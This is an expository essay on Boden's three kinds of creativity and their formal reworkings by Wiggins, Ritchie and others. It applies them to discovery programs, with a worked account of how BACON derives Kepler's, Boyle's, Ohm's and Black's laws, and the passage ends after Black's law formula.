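# Boden's three kinds of creativity applied to scientific discovery programs

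## What Boden's three kinds of creativity are

The philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden (1936–2025) divided creativity into three kinds: combinational, exploratory and transformational. In combinational creativity, a mind or a program puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way. In exploratory creativity, it searches among the ideas that an existing way of thinking allows. In transformational creativity, it changes that way of thinking so that previously impossible ideas become possible.

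Boden first published the account in 1990 in *The Creative Mind*, and she wrote a short statement of all three kinds for the second edition (Boden 2004). Her subject was the human mind, but she turned to computer programs because writing a program requires spelling out steps that a psychologist can leave vague. Some of the programs she discussed were discovery programs, which are computer systems that people build or use to find laws, concepts, hypotheses, algorithms or proofs. The division is useful for such systems because a striking result does not show how the program reached it. The program may have found something that its makers' rules already allowed, or it may have altered those rules.

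### New, surprising and valuable

Boden defines a creative idea as one that is new, surprising and valuable. She uses "idea" broadly, to include scientific theories, recipes and steam engines. An idea is P-creative (P for psychological) if it is new to the mind that had it, and H-creative (H for historical) if, as far as anyone knows, nobody had it before. If a twelve-year-old who has never read *Macbeth* compares sleep to someone knitting up a torn sleeve, the idea is P-creative but not H-creative, because Shakespeare had it first. Every H-creative idea is also P-creative. Boden treats P-creativity as the basic notion because explaining how a mind arrives at a thought it never had before is the same problem whether or not someone else had the thought earlier.

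The same is true of programs. BACON, a family of programs that Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and colleagues developed from the mid-1970s, recovered Boyle's law, Ohm's law and Kepler's third law from the data of earlier centuries. Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, counts most of BACON's results as only P-creative. One exception is a version of Black's law of heat exchange that is more general than the original. Whether an idea is historically new is a separate question from which kind of creativity produced it. Boden considers most of the H-creative work of professional scientists to be exploration, even Crick and Watson's. A program may therefore produce an important new theorem without changing any rules.

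Boden matches each kind of creativity to a different sort of surprise. The first is surprise at an unlikely event, such as an outsider winning the Derby. The second is surprise at finding that an idea belongs to a familiar style, which nobody had noticed. The third is astonishment at an idea that had seemed impossible.

### Combination, exploration and transformation

Combinational creativity produces an unfamiliar combination of familiar ideas. One of Boden's scientific examples is William Harvey's description of the heart as a pump. Hearts and pumps were both familiar, but the link between them was new. Boden also requires a combination to have a point, and this one did because hearts and pumps share a structure. Shaking marbles in a bag also produces new combinations, and a computer can pair stored concepts endlessly, but hardly any of the pairs are worth keeping. For that reason, Boden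 judged in 2009 that combinational creativity was the hardest of the three kinds for machines, though the easiest for people. She argued that no program had the everyday and cultural knowledge that lets a reader see why sleep is like mending. Large language models, which learn from an enormous body of human writing, have since weakened that premise.

The other two kinds depend on the notion of a conceptual space, which is the set of ideas that the rules of a given way of thinking allow. These rules are generative, like those of grammar. Someone who follows the rules of English can produce a sentence that no one has uttered before. The space of noughts and crosses is so small that players exhausted it long ago, while that of chess is finite but too large for anyone to exhaust. Theories in chemistry and styles of painting also have conceptual spaces, though many of their rules are unwritten.

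Exploratory creativity means finding new ideas that the existing rules of a conceptual space allow. Mendeleev's periodic table, for example, arranged the known elements by their properties, and chemists inferred from its gaps that unknown elements must exist. Those who later found these elements discovered something new without changing the table's rules. Boden compares this to driving down a side road that is on the map but that the driver has never taken before.

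Transformational creativity changes a rule of a conceptual space so that previously impossible ideas become possible. Boden (1994), in *Précis of The creative mind*, separates improbable ideas, which are unusual combinations, from ideas that a particular conceptual space could not have generated at all. To call an idea impossible in this sense, one has to name the rules that excluded it. This is easy in Euclidean geometry, where the angles of a triangle always add up to 180 degrees and geometers could get another sum only by giving up the axiom about parallels.

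### Kekulé's benzene ring

Boden's favourite example of transformation is the structure of benzene. In 1858 August Kekulé had proposed that organic molecules are strings of carbon atoms. Each atom has a valency, the fixed number of links it can form, which is four for carbon and one for hydrogen. Chemists looked for a string that accounted for a compound's atoms and how it reacted. This worked for ethyl alcohol and many other compounds, but not for benzene. Experiments showed that benzene has six carbon atoms and six hydrogen atoms. But in a string of six carbons, each of the two end atoms has three spare links and each of the four inner atoms has two, so the string has room for 2 × 3 + 4 × 2 = 14 hydrogens. Chemists could not explain the difference by doubling or tripling some of the links between carbons, because those extra links should have let benzene take up chlorine atoms, and it did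 not.

Kekulé closed the string into a ring. By his own account, the idea came to him as he dozed by the fire and saw a snake seize its own tail. In a ring, each carbon has two neighbours and two links left for hydrogen, so the count falls only to 12 hydrogens. He therefore also made three of the six links between carbons double. Each carbon then uses one link on one neighbour and two on the other, which leaves one for hydrogen and gives six hydrogens in all. To explain why all the carbon atoms were alike, he added that the single and double links keep changing places. Some chemists resisted, and rival diagrams circulated for years. But the ring led to aromatic chemistry, the study of benzene's many derivatives, which chemists could not have described while every molecule had to be a string.

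Boden argues that ordinary heuristics, rules of thumb that steer a search, would have been enough for Kekulé to make his discovery, though she does not claim to know how he actually thought. One heuristic is to drop a constraint, in this case "strings only". Another is to consider the negative of some feature, so that an open curve becomes a closed one. Programmers can write such heuristics into a machine.

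In the same book, Boden also calls the passage from string to ring an "exploratory step" and lists it under normal science, the everyday puzzle-solving that the historian Thomas Kuhn contrasted with scientific revolutions. The step can be defended as either transformation or exploration. It was a transformation in that Kekulé gave up the rule that molecules are strings. But he kept the valencies of carbon and hydrogen and based his whole argument on them, so the ring was also one more structure that the wider theory of valency allowed. The classification depends on which rules one takes to define the space and how much weight each carries.

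### Deep rules and shallow rules

Boden uses an example from architecture to show that some rules are more fundamental than others because more choices depend on them. In 1981 Hank Koning and Julie Eizenberg wrote a shape grammar, a set of step-by-step design rules, for Frank Lloyd Wright's Prairie houses. It generates all the houses of this type that Wright designed and others he did not. The designer settles the fireplace early, and many later choices depend on it, so adding a second fireplace alters the whole structure. Balconies come late, and only their own look and ornament depend on them, so adding one changes the house little.

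A choice can be deep, however, without changing the rules. The grammar permits several fireplaces, and Wright occasionally built them, so a designer who adds one is still exploring. Boden writes in *Creativity and artificial intelligence* (1998) that different choices about fireplaces can give more fundamental surprises than balconies in unexpected places, all within one space. A program can thus reach a startling result by a deep choice under fixed rules, and changing a rule can give a dull result if little depends on that rule.

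Boden calls a small, superficial change of rule a tweak, and she counts tweaking as part of exploration. Any change of rule, however trivial, makes possible some structure that was impossible before, so a strict reading of her definition would count every change as a transformation. Someone therefore has to decide whether a given change is a tweak or a transformation. In 1998 Boden wrote that this is "to some extent a matter of judgement", and that the distinction gets clearer as the space gets better defined. By 2009 she denied that there is any clear-cut line. In the comments on her essay *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (National Humanities Center, 2010), the computer scientist Alan Bundy objected that changing the rules is itself a search among possible rules, and Boden agreed that the distinction is not "sharp".

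People can argue more productively about whether something fits a style when the space is well defined. Boden discusses a program that designs villas in the manner of Palladio. Palladio almost never built a cylindrical room, so people may disagree about whether a villa with one still belongs to the style. They know what they disagree about because the program's author had to state the rules. Boden says the spaces in human minds are idealisations, like the ideal gas in physics, whereas a program needs exact ones. BACON is therefore an easier case than Kekulé, because its programmers wrote out its rules line by line. A neural network lacks this advantage because nobody wrote out its rules.

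Terry Dartnall, who reviewed the book, thought the notion of a conceptual space too vague. In *Conceptual Spaces and Creative Minds*, Dartnall (2005) points out that a generative system builds its products from basic elements according to rules, as a grammar builds sentences from words. Some creative work has no such elements to combine. A potter shapes a lump of clay, and a person who draws a face has no stock of cheekbone curves to put together. Either exploration and transformation do not cover such work, or Boden needs to explain how a conceptual space can exist without elements. The objection has force for sculpture but much less for discovery programs, whose formulas, code and proofs do consist of elements arranged by rules.

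Another of Dartnall's complaints does apply here. Verdi's Requiem belongs to the space of possible combinations of notes, but saying so explains nothing about it. Similarly, every computer program belongs to the space of texts that its programming language permits. If that were the relevant space, a system that writes programs in a fixed language could never transform it. The rules that define the space must be narrower and closer to how people in the field think about their problem.

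### Generating ideas and judging them

Boden argued in 1998 that programmers would find it easier to make machines generate new ideas than evaluate them. She defines creative ideas as valuable as well as new, so a change of rules that yields only rubbish isn't creative. Genetic algorithms can easily change a program's rules at random, and then either the program or a person picks the best results to breed from. Karl Sims's graphics program of 1991 could nest one image-making program inside another, and its pictures often looked nothing like the ones they were bred from. But Sims did not know which visual qualities to favour, so he or a visitor to the exhibition had to choose the survivors. The sculptor William Latham wanted to keep a recognisable style, so he let his own program vary only minor features such as numerical parameters.

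Transformation makes the difficulty worse. While a program stays inside a well-built space, its makers can leave value implicit in the rules. If a grammar yields only acceptable Prairie houses, the program doesn't have to evaluate them. Once the rules change, they no longer guarantee acceptable results, and the new structures have to be judged by standards that differ at least partly from the old ones. Someone has to state those standards precisely enough for a machine to apply, or at least build in the features that evolving standards can work on. People can seldom say what they like about a Bach fugue, let alone about a kind of music they have never heard. Boden gave this as a main reason why most creative programs of the time only explored. The mathematical program AM, which she classed as transformational, produced many more useless items than powerful ideas.

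Boden grants that the criteria for evaluating ideas are steadier in science than in art, and that programs can often apply them automatically, as in the design of new molecules for medicine. A discovery program can have an evaluator, a part that scores candidates, such as a test program, a proof checker or an experiment. The evaluator can determine whether a law fits the data or a proof is valid, but not whether the law or theorem is interesting. Boden observes in *Creativity in a Nutshell* that interest depends on the other theories of the day and on social questions such as medical use, and philosophers have never settled what "simplicity" or "elegance" means in a theory. Her argument about evaluation is therefore strong for the choice of problems and concepts, and much weaker where a test can decide whether a result is correct.

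Her standard for full success combines the two difficulties. Boden wrote in 1998 that the "ultimate vindication" of creative AI would be a program whose new ideas at first perplexed or even repelled people, and which then persuaded them that the ideas were valuable. She thought this was a very long way off. The test is severe, and some people fail it. Ignaz Semmelweis told doctors that they could prevent childbed fever by washing their hands, but they reviled him for it, and he died before the idea was accepted. Passing the test would be strong evidence that a program had transformational creativity, but failing would prove little, because an idea can be transformational and valuable long before its author convinces anyone.

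### The programs

The table covers discovery programs from the 1970s to 2026. The last column lists the materials and rules that people supplied before each run, because these define the space against which any later change is judged.

| Program | Date | Task | What people gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| BACON | From the mid-1970s | Find numerical laws in experimental data | Data on chosen variables; heuristics for seeking constants, straight-line relations, ratios and products |
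| AM | 1976 | Propose mathematical concepts and conjectures | Elementary concepts, mostly from set theory; heuristics for extending them and rating their interest |
| EURISKO | Early 1980s | Develop new heuristics as well as new concepts, in several fields | Starting heuristics; specialist knowledge of each field |
| Adam, a robot scientist | 2009 | Find which yeast genes code for certain enzymes | A logical model of yeast metabolism; gene databases; laboratory robots |
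| Laboratory agents that use language models | From 2023 | Plan experiments and in some cases run them | A trained language model; a research goal; software tools or instruments |
| FunSearch | 2023 | Find programs that solve mathematical and computing problems | A language model; a program skeleton; an evaluator |
| AlphaEvolve | 2025 | Improve algorithms in mathematics and computing | Language models; a starting program; an evaluator |
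| Self-modifying agents such as the Darwin Gödel Machine | 2025 | Rewrite their own code to do better at programming tasks | A trained language model; a first version of the agent; benchmark tests |
| General AI models | 2025–2026 | Prove open mathematical conjectures | Training on a large body of human writing, mathematics included; a statement of the problem; in some cases a proof checker |

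## How a change of conceptual space is defined formally

Boden left open which rules define a conceptual space, and the verdict on Kekulé's ring depends on that choice. In *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems* (2006), the computer scientist Geraint Wiggins tried to fill this gap by restating her account in terms of sets and rules. He separates three sets of rules that Boden had combined or left implicit. Most later formal work revises or disputes his framework.

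### The universe, the space and the search

Wiggins starts with a universe, U, which contains every possible concept, finished or unfinished, including an empty one that serves as a blank page. A set of rules, R, picks out the concepts that count as members of some kind, such as molecules or chorales. These members make up the conceptual space, C:

C = {c in U such that c satisfies R}

Transformation is meaningful only if U is larger than C. If the two were equal, a searcher could in principle reach every concept by exploring, so transformation would be unnecessary. Wiggins's axiom mistakenly describes conceptual spaces as "non-strict" subsets of U, which permits C = U. Lahikainen, Ady and Guckelsberger (2024), in *Creativity and Markov Decision Processes*, state the axiom with "strict" instead.

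A second set of rules, T, describes how a particular searcher moves through the conceptual space. The search uses an agenda, an ordered list of concepts to work on, and each step turns one agenda into the next. Wiggins separates R from T because R is what people in a field agree on, whereas T is one individual's technique. An expert organist can harmonise a melody in Bach's style at sight, while a student struggles to do it at all. Both follow the same R but use different Ts. A third set, E, identifies which concepts are valuable, and it has to be separate from R because a well-formed theory can still be a bad one.

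Separating R from T allows two kinds of transformation. An R-transformation changes which concepts belong to the space, which is what Boden meant by transformational creativity. A T-transformation changes only the searcher's method, which may lead to a concept in the space that the old method would never have found. Boden's account has no explicit counterpart to T-transformation.

### From x to x²

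Suppose a program looks for a formula to fit some data. Let U be all the expressions built from x with addition and multiplication. R allows only sums of x, so C contains x, 2x, 3x and so on without end. T starts at x and adds x to the latest expression, at most three times, so the search reaches only x, 2x, 3x and 4x. E accepts an expression if it fits the data exactly.

Suppose the data are 5, 10 and 15 when x is 1, 2 and 3. The right formula is 5x, which R allows but T never reaches. Wiggins calls this generative uninspiration and usually fixes it with a T-transformation. Here, permitting a fourth addition is enough.

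Now suppose the data are 1, 4 and 9. No multiple of x fits, because the first value requires 1x and the second requires 2x. The space contains nothing of value, which Wiggins calls conceptual uninspiration, and searching it further will not help. Changing R to admit products makes x² a legitimate expression, but the program still won't find it because T can only add, so T has to change too.

A case is hopeless when nothing in U can fit the data. This happens, for example, if the data include the value 2 when x is 4, because every expression built from x by adding and multiplying is at least 4 there. Only the program's designer can fix this, by enlarging U.

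The program can also be described with an R that allows both operators from the start and a T that chooses at each step between adding x and multiplying by x. It then reaches the same formula, x², on its first step by exploration, without changing any rule. Whether reaching x² counts as transformation therefore depends on whether multiplication was introduced before the run or during it.

Putting every operator into R at the beginning makes the search larger. Three steps using only addition yield four expressions, counting x itself, while three steps with a choice of two operators yield 15. After ten steps the totals are 11 and 2,047. Setting C equal to U makes transformation unnecessary only for a searcher that can search all of U. A narrow space saves work as long as the answer lies inside it, but a searcher that starts with one needs some way to widen it.

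Wiggins uses the framework to dispute Boden's view that transformation is generally more significant than exploration. Exploration may find an extraordinary concept without any change to R, the rules that define the conceptual space, and changing R may add only a single dull concept.

### Transformation as search at the meta-level

R and T are themselves expressions in some language, so the possible rule sets form a universe of their own that can be searched. This meta-level search needs its own three sets of rules, which define which rule sets are well formed, how to get from one to another, and which are good. Wiggins suggests that, at a minimum, a new rule set is good if it makes available a new concept that is valuable under the original E. Because the search over rule sets has the same form as the search over concepts, he concludes that transformational creativity is exploratory creativity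 at the meta-level, as Alan Bundy had conjectured informally. *Evaluating AI Musical Creativity* (2026) still uses this definition, describing transformation as exploring systems within a larger set of systems.

In the example, the meta-level search might have a menu of three operator sets: {+}, {×} and {+, ×}. The program tries {+} and finds nothing that fits 1, 4 and 9. It then tries {×}, finds x² and keeps the new rule. It has changed its own R, but by choosing from a menu that someone else wrote, so it will never try division. A further level could search over menus. Wiggins asks what such a level would mean but leaves the question for later work.

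Wiggins's condition on good rule sets keeps E, the rules for evaluating concepts, fixed. Boden had expected new structures to need at least partly new standards. Wiggins replies with her own example of the benzene ring. Chemists judged the ring by the same test that string molecules had failed, which was whether the theory explained the chemical data. This is encouraging for discovery programs, because a proof checker or an experiment can still score candidates after the rules for generating them have changed.

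Wiggins also requires that the creator be in some sense aware of its rules. Otherwise, he says, a lucky change is "serendipitous" creativity and not transformation. He connects this awareness with the self-awareness people attribute to artists. The mathematics requires much less than self-awareness, because a program that stores its rules as data, and can read and rewrite them, has all the access a meta-level search requires.

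A search can also leave the space before the rules change, which Wiggins calls aberration. Suppose R permits only sums but the program multiplies, producing x² and x³. Given the data 1, 4 and 9, E accepts x² and rejects x³. Wiggins proposes using the accepted results to revise R and the rejected ones to restrain T. A program could then change a rule after breaking it, without choosing from a list of alternatives prepared in advance.

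In his 2000 presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, Bruce Buchanan argued "that the key to creativity is at the metalevel" (quoted in Luke and Cronin, *Transformation Is All You Need*, 2026). He complained that most programs worked with one vocabulary, one method and one standard of success, all of which their programmers had fixed. A meta-level program could try many versions of each and keep whichever solved the problem best. He thought computers had become fast enough to attack one problem in thousands of ways. Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program was an early precedent. It scored positions with a formula, and it both adjusted the weights and selected the terms. However, Samuel had supplied the list of possible terms, so this program too was choosing from given options.

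### Ritchie's objections and repairs

The computer scientist Graeme Ritchie was more sceptical. He argued in 2006 that "conceptual space" and "transformation" were still too vague for anyone to test Boden's claim that transformation produces the highest form of creativity. He added that this need not stop anyone from writing creative programs. He also set out what a usable notion of a conceptual space must let people do, and Schapiro, Black and Varshney (2025), in *Transformational Creativity in Science*, list his five operations:

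- locate an item in the space
- rate two items for similarity
- infer the space from examples
- generate a new item
- revise the space so that it admits a given item

All five are easy for sums of x. A historian could attempt each of them for a conceptual space such as that of nineteenth-century chemistry, but other historians might well get different answers.

In *A closer look at creativity as search*, Ritchie (2012) noted that Wiggins's meta-level sorts possible systems into the well formed, the valued and the reachable, but does not define when one system is a transformation of another. He added a definition within the same framework. The meta-level search must be able to reach the new system from the old one, and the two systems must differ in which concepts they accept. A difference of one concept is enough, so the rule "sums of x, and also x²" is a transformation of "sums of x", just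 as a rule that admits every product is. Ritchie remarks that people who think of transformation as radical change may want a stronger definition. Boden was one of them, since she counted small rule changes as tweaks.

Ritchie also left open whether real programs would contain two separate levels, or whether the levels are only a way of describing what programs do. If they are only descriptive, the choice of description needs its own justification.

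### One act, several descriptions

Johnson (2005), in *Search and notions of creativity*, asks whether there is a real difference between exploring and transforming. Suppose a program searches for melodies, defined as sequences of notes in one key. If someone then wants a melody that changes key halfway through, the definition has to expand. Relative to the first definition, this is a transformation. But everything a composer does also lies within the space of physically possible actions, and relative to that space the composer has only explored.

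Johnson uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's levels of possibility, which are logical, physical, biological, historical and actual. A flying horse is physically possible in some form but biologically impossible. A meat-eating horse is biologically possible, but horses never had a history that would have produced one. "Impossible" always refers to one of these levels, so people who disagree about whether an idea was impossible may have different levels in mind. Johnson doubts, however, that anyone can imagine searching all physically possible actions. Any search can be described as taking place within the widest space of possibilities, but that description explains very little about how a particular search went.

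Lahikainen and colleagues show most clearly that whether a conceptual space counts as changed depends on how the system is described. They used a standard model of a learning agent, the Markov decision process, in which the agent moves between states by choosing actions and receives rewards. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and training usually changes the policy to earn more reward. They found eleven candidates for what a "concept" could be in such a model and worked out three in detail.

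In the first version, concepts are states. The agent cannot add states to its world, so R-transformation is impossible, and learning a new policy is only a T-transformation. In the second version, concepts are transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the state that follows. The space contains the transitions whose probability exceeds some threshold. A new policy can change the space by moving a transition's probability above or below that threshold. The third version treats whole sequences of states and actions in the same way.

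The same training can count as a change of method or a change of conceptual space, depending on whether concepts are defined as states or as transitions. For example, suppose an agent at a fork turns right 5 per cent of the time and left otherwise, and training raises the 5 per cent to 50. If concepts are states, both branches were already in the space, so only the agent's method has changed. If concepts are transitions and the threshold is 10 per cent, training has brought turning right into the space, so the agent has carried out an R-transformation.

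Lahikainen and colleagues suggest criteria for choosing among the versions. One is closeness to Boden's meaning, and they fault the first version on this criterion because it rules out R-transformation. This is a fair way to develop a theory of creativity. But using the chosen version as evidence that learning agents transform their spaces would be circular, because it was chosen partly for allowing transformation.

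One remedy is to fix the description in advance. *Universe of Thoughts* (2025) divides a task's rules into fixed requirements and changeable assumptions, and counts only changes to the assumptions as transformation. This gives a definite answer about whether a change is transformational, but the answer depends on how someone divided the rules. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026) calls testing for transformational creativity an open and potentially unsolvable problem, because whoever designs the test must first specify the larger space into which a system might move, which is already a transformational task. This objection is serious for tests prepared in advance, but it has less force after a run, when people can compare the known result with the rules in the program's original code.

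### Rules that depend on other rules

None of this separates large changes from small ones. Schapiro and colleagues try to do so by drawing a scientific conceptual space as a graph. Each node is a rule that limits which ideas are acceptable, and an arrow from one rule to another means the first presupposes the second. The arrows never form a loop, and rules that presuppose no others are axioms. In Newtonian physics, for example, the formula for momentum, p = mv, depends on the axiom that space and time are absolute. Relativity replaced that axiom, and the formula had to become p = mv/√(1 − v²/c²), which is close to the old one only at speeds far below that of light.

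They define the transformative potential of a rule as the number of rules that depend on it, directly or through others. This quantifies Boden's contrast between a fireplace, on which much of a house depends, and a balcony. They then prove that in any space that contains rules besides its axioms, the rule with the greatest transformative potential is an axiom.

Any rule r that is not an axiom presupposes some other rule, u. Everything that depends on r also depends on u, and r itself depends on u. Therefore u has at least one more dependent than r, so r cannot have the most dependents.

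The argument is sound, but the result follows almost directly from how the definition counts dependence. It is also weaker than the theorem's title, according to which modifying axioms has the most transformative potential. The proof shows only that some axiom has the highest score, not that every axiom outscores every other rule. The definition allows a disconnected graph, so an axiom that nothing depends on scores zero, while an ordinary rule elsewhere could score ten.

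A high score means that a change would have far-reaching effects, not that it would be valuable. Schapiro and colleagues use the change to Euclid's parallel postulate, which produced the non-Euclidean geometries, as one of their historical examples. Euclid first uses this postulate in his twenty-ninth proposition. He already uses the postulate that a straight line can join any two points in his first proposition, so far more depends on that one. Dropping the straight-line postulate would therefore be the greater transformation by the count of dependents, even though it would leave very little geometry to do.

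The score also depends on how the field is described. "Molecules are strings" is an axiom if the graph of chemistry contains nothing more basic, but an ordinary rule if the graph makes it depend on valency. Schapiro and colleagues expect their theory to suit formal fields best, such as mathematics and computer science, where people have already written down many of the dependencies. Many discovery programs work in those fields, so the graph may help show how far a rule change extends, provided someone judges the change's value separately.

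### Replacing rules with probabilities

Some systems come to search very differently without ever breaking a rule of membership. *Transforming Exploratory Creativity with DeLeNoX* (Liapis, Martínez and colleagues, 2013) describes a program that draws small spaceships for computer games. Throughout, each ship must be in one connected piece and fill at least half the height and half the width of the image. In one phase, the program looks for ships that differ as much as possible from one another. In the next, a neural network learns to compress those ships, and the program uses the features the network has learned to measure difference in the following search.

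The later searches find ships that the earlier ones could have found in principle but were very unlikely to. In Wiggins's terms, R stays fixed and T changes, though E arguably changes too, because the program now has a different standard of novelty. Liapis and colleagues regard the difference between exploration and transformation as "quantitative rather than qualitative". A fixed search method can keep a program from finding some designs just as surely as a rule that excludes them.

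Luke and Cronin go further and drop the rules of membership altogether. In their view, the benzene ring was always a valid concept for Kekulé, but so unusual that he was unlikely to think of it. They replace R with what they call a topology, which gives the probability that a searcher will find each concept, given what it has already found. Transformation is a change of topology. When the searcher gets stuck, it looks for a better topology, judging each by the value and novelty of the concepts it has led to. Luke and Cronin expect this search to be much slower than the search for concepts, and probably to need a different measure of success. Searchers can also pass a successful topology to one another, as when a teacher tells students to think of negotiation as problem solving.

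On this account, 5x and x² no longer differ in kind. Both have low probabilities, and a new topology may raise either. The account suits neural networks, because nobody wrote down their rules but people can estimate how often they produce a given output. However, it removes Boden's distinction between the improbable and the impossible. Almost any learning shifts some probabilities, so someone has to decide how large a shift counts as a new topology. Luke and Cronin accept that this makes transformation common, and think it is common in everyday life. They also concede that machines may have little use for it. If people need new ways of seeing a problem mainly because their memory is small and their habits are strong, computers may not need them.

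### Is combination a separate kind?

Wiggins's 2006 framework has two kinds of creativity, whereas Boden has three. It includes combination only as something that T may do, since a search step can take several items from the agenda and join them. For example, if the x program may add any two expressions it has already found, it can produce 2x, 4x and then 5x, reaching 5x in three additions instead of four with no change to R. Johnson considers search spaces in which a program can build reusable parts, and asks whether building a whole vocabulary of such parts inside a large space might be more transformational than a pedestrian change to a trivial space.

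Wiggins's revised framework, published in Veale and Cardoso's *Computational Creativity* (2019), has a section on combination. Luke and Cronin still group combination with exploration, because both apply operators the searcher already has, whereas transformation changes the operators.

By contrast, the philosopher Paul Thagard treats combination as the basis of all creativity. He has argued since the 1980s, beginning with *Conceptual Combination and Scientific Discovery*, that scientists form new concepts by combining old ones. The concept of a sound wave, for example, combines what people hear with what they see on water. He later examined 100 scientific discoveries and 100 inventions and concluded that all of them resulted from combining mental representations, which may be pictures as well as words.

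If every discovery is a combination, calling Kekulé's ring a combination does not distinguish it from a routine compound, though Thagard may well be right about how ideas arise in the mind. Dartnall objected that *Hamlet* is in no significant sense a combination of existing elements, and Boden answered that she had never thought it was. She said that the imagery of such a work combines ideas, but its plot is a complex structure that requires exploration and transformation.

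Her reply suggests that the three kinds can overlap. Combination concerns what went into an idea, while exploration and transformation concern whether the idea required a change of rules. One discovery can therefore be both a combination and a transformation, though a combination can also leave the rules unchanged. *Evaluating AI Musical Creativity* classes one model as closer to combinational, although its makers called it transformational, because it recombines users' inputs under fixed rules.

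Keeping combination as a separate category is still useful in practice, because researchers can ask a person or a language model to combine given concepts, and score the result, without first describing a conceptual space. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) measures combination this way, but has to define the other two kinds of creativity by reference to a space and its rules.

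### Four questions about a discovery program

A verdict on a discovery program needs answers to four questions:

1. Which rules held before the run?
2. Which of them changed?
3. Who changed them?
4. What valued result did the change make possible?

The first answer has to come from the program's code and inputs, not its results. Otherwise, people can redraw the space afterwards to suit the verdict they prefer. The answer should also be no wider than the program's working rules, which for the x program means "sums of x".

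The second question separates changes in R from changes in T and E. A program that has learned to search the same space better differs from one that has admitted a new kind of object, even if the first program's result matters more.

The third is necessary because people often revise a program between runs. A programmer may add multiplication by hand, the program may pick it from a menu, or the program may multiply against the rules and then revise them because the result fits. All three cases produce x², but in the first the programmer made the transformation, and in the second the programmer had at least written the menu.

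The fourth question applies Wiggins's condition that a new rule set must yield something valuable according to E. It also requires a check that the old rules could not have produced the same result. If the x program acquires multiplication and then reports 5x, the result should not be credited to the new operator, because a fourth addition would have produced the same formula.

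## BACON: finding laws among given variables

BACON searches tables of measurements for a quantity that stays the same while the measurements change. Its versions ran from BACON.1 to BACON.6. In *Scientific Discovery as Problem Solving*, Simon, Langley and Bradshaw (1981) used BACON.4 to argue that scientific discovery is ordinary problem solving, a search shortened by rules of thumb, and needs no special mental mechanism.

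BACON.4 consists of rules that each pair a condition with an action. Three of them do most of the work on numbers:

- If a quantity has the same value in every row, propose that it is constant.
- If two quantities rise together, compute their ratio.
- If one quantity rises as another falls, compute their product.

The program adds each new ratio or product to the table as another column, then applies the same rules to that column.

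### Kepler's third law

Kepler's third law relates a planet's average distance from the sun, D, to the time it takes to complete an orbit, P. In the table, D is in multiples of the Earth's distance and P is in years.

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.606 | 0.621 | 0.998 |
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.862 | 0.439 | 2.282 | 1.001 |

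D and P rise together, so BACON computes D/P. This ratio falls as D rises, so the program multiplies the ratio by D and gets D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies those two terms and gets D³/P², which is close to 1 for all three planets. BACON tolerates small deviations, so it stops and reports a constant. This is Kepler's third law, which states that the square of the period is proportional to the cube of the distance.

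D²/P also rises with D, so BACON could have taken their ratio, but that would have led back to D/P, which is already in the table. A separate check prevents the program from adding duplicate columns.

These rules define a small conceptual space. Miller and Banerjee (2025), in *The BACON system for equation discovery from scientific data*, rebuilt BACON.1 and listed the terms it can form from two variables. Each is a whole-number power of one variable times a whole-number power of the other, where a negative power means division. At the lowest step limit that lets their version find Kepler's law, the sizes of the two exponents can add up to at most five, which is just enough to include D³/P². That term was therefore in the space before the program received any planetary data. In Wiggins's terms, R allows these products of powers, T consists of the rules about rising and falling, and E is the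 test for constancy. All three stay the same throughout the run, so finding Kepler's law this way is exploration.

### Laws with more variables

BACON.4 handles several variables by changing one at a time. For a gas, it first holds the amount n and the temperature T fixed, varies the pressure p, and reads off the volume V. It finds that pV is constant, which is Boyle's law. With n at 1 and T at 300, the constant is 2,496. BACON.4 then treats such constants as data. It repeats the procedure at other temperatures and finds that pV/T is always 8.32. When it also varies n, it finds that pV/nT = 8.32, which is the ideal gas law.

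BACON.5 has a stronger numerical method, which Langley, Bradshaw and Simon (1982), in *Data-Driven and Expectation-Driven Discovery of Empirical Laws*, explain with the formula y = 3x² + 2x + 1. The program computes how fast y changes with x, then how fast that rate changes, until it reaches a constant. It uses the constant to work out the term in x², subtracts that term from the data and repeats the process on what is left. When the temperatures were in degrees Celsius, the gas law it found contained the number −273, which is absolute zero on that scale and which nobody had supplied. BACON.5 reached this physically important quantity by exploring a space of polynomials that its programmers had built in.

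### When a column contains only names

BACON's ability to introduce "intrinsic properties" is the hardest feature to reconcile with calling the program purely exploratory. Suppose an experimenter connects three batteries to three wires in turn and measures only the current. The batteries and wires have names but no numerical values, so BACON has no other numbers to combine with the current.

| | Wire X | Wire Y | Wire Z |
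|---|---|---|---|
| Battery A | 3.476 | 4.876 | 3.059 |
| Battery B | 3.978 | 5.580 | 3.501 |
| Battery C | 5.563 | 7.803 | 4.895 |

When a measured quantity depends on a variable whose values are only names, such as which wire is used, a rule in BACON.5 creates a new numerical variable and assigns one value to each name. Here it assigns each wire the current it carried with battery A. A physicist would call this variable conductance. So far the step is circular, because dividing battery A's currents by these values must give 1.

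The definition stops being circular when the program reuses the stored values. For battery B, the current divided by the conductance is 1.144 for all three wires, and for battery C it is 1.600. The definition did not guarantee this, since the ratio could have varied from wire to wire. BACON.5 then assigns the batteries voltages of 1, 1.144 and 1.600. This gives a form of Ohm's law, current equals voltage times conductance, which accounts for nine measurements with six numbers.

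Specific heat came about in the same way. Equal masses of water at 80 and 20 degrees reach 50 degrees when mixed. If the cooler liquid is mercury, the mixture reaches about 78, because mercury takes much less heat to warm up. Many eighteenth-century writers held that the final temperature depended only on the amounts of the two substances. Around 1760 Joseph Black explained the difference between the two results by giving each substance its own number, the specific heat.

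Bradshaw, Langley and Simon (1983), in *Studying Scientific Discovery by Computer Simulation*, describe how BACON can reach Black's law. It begins with two equal portions of water and varies one starting temperature, then the other. The final temperature changes by half as much each time. Next it varies the masses and finds how they weight the average. When mercury replaces water, the formula no longer fits, so the program introduces a coefficient whose value depends on the liquid. The finished law is

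final temperature = (c₁m₁t₁ + c₂m₂t₂) / (c₁m₁ + c₂m₂)

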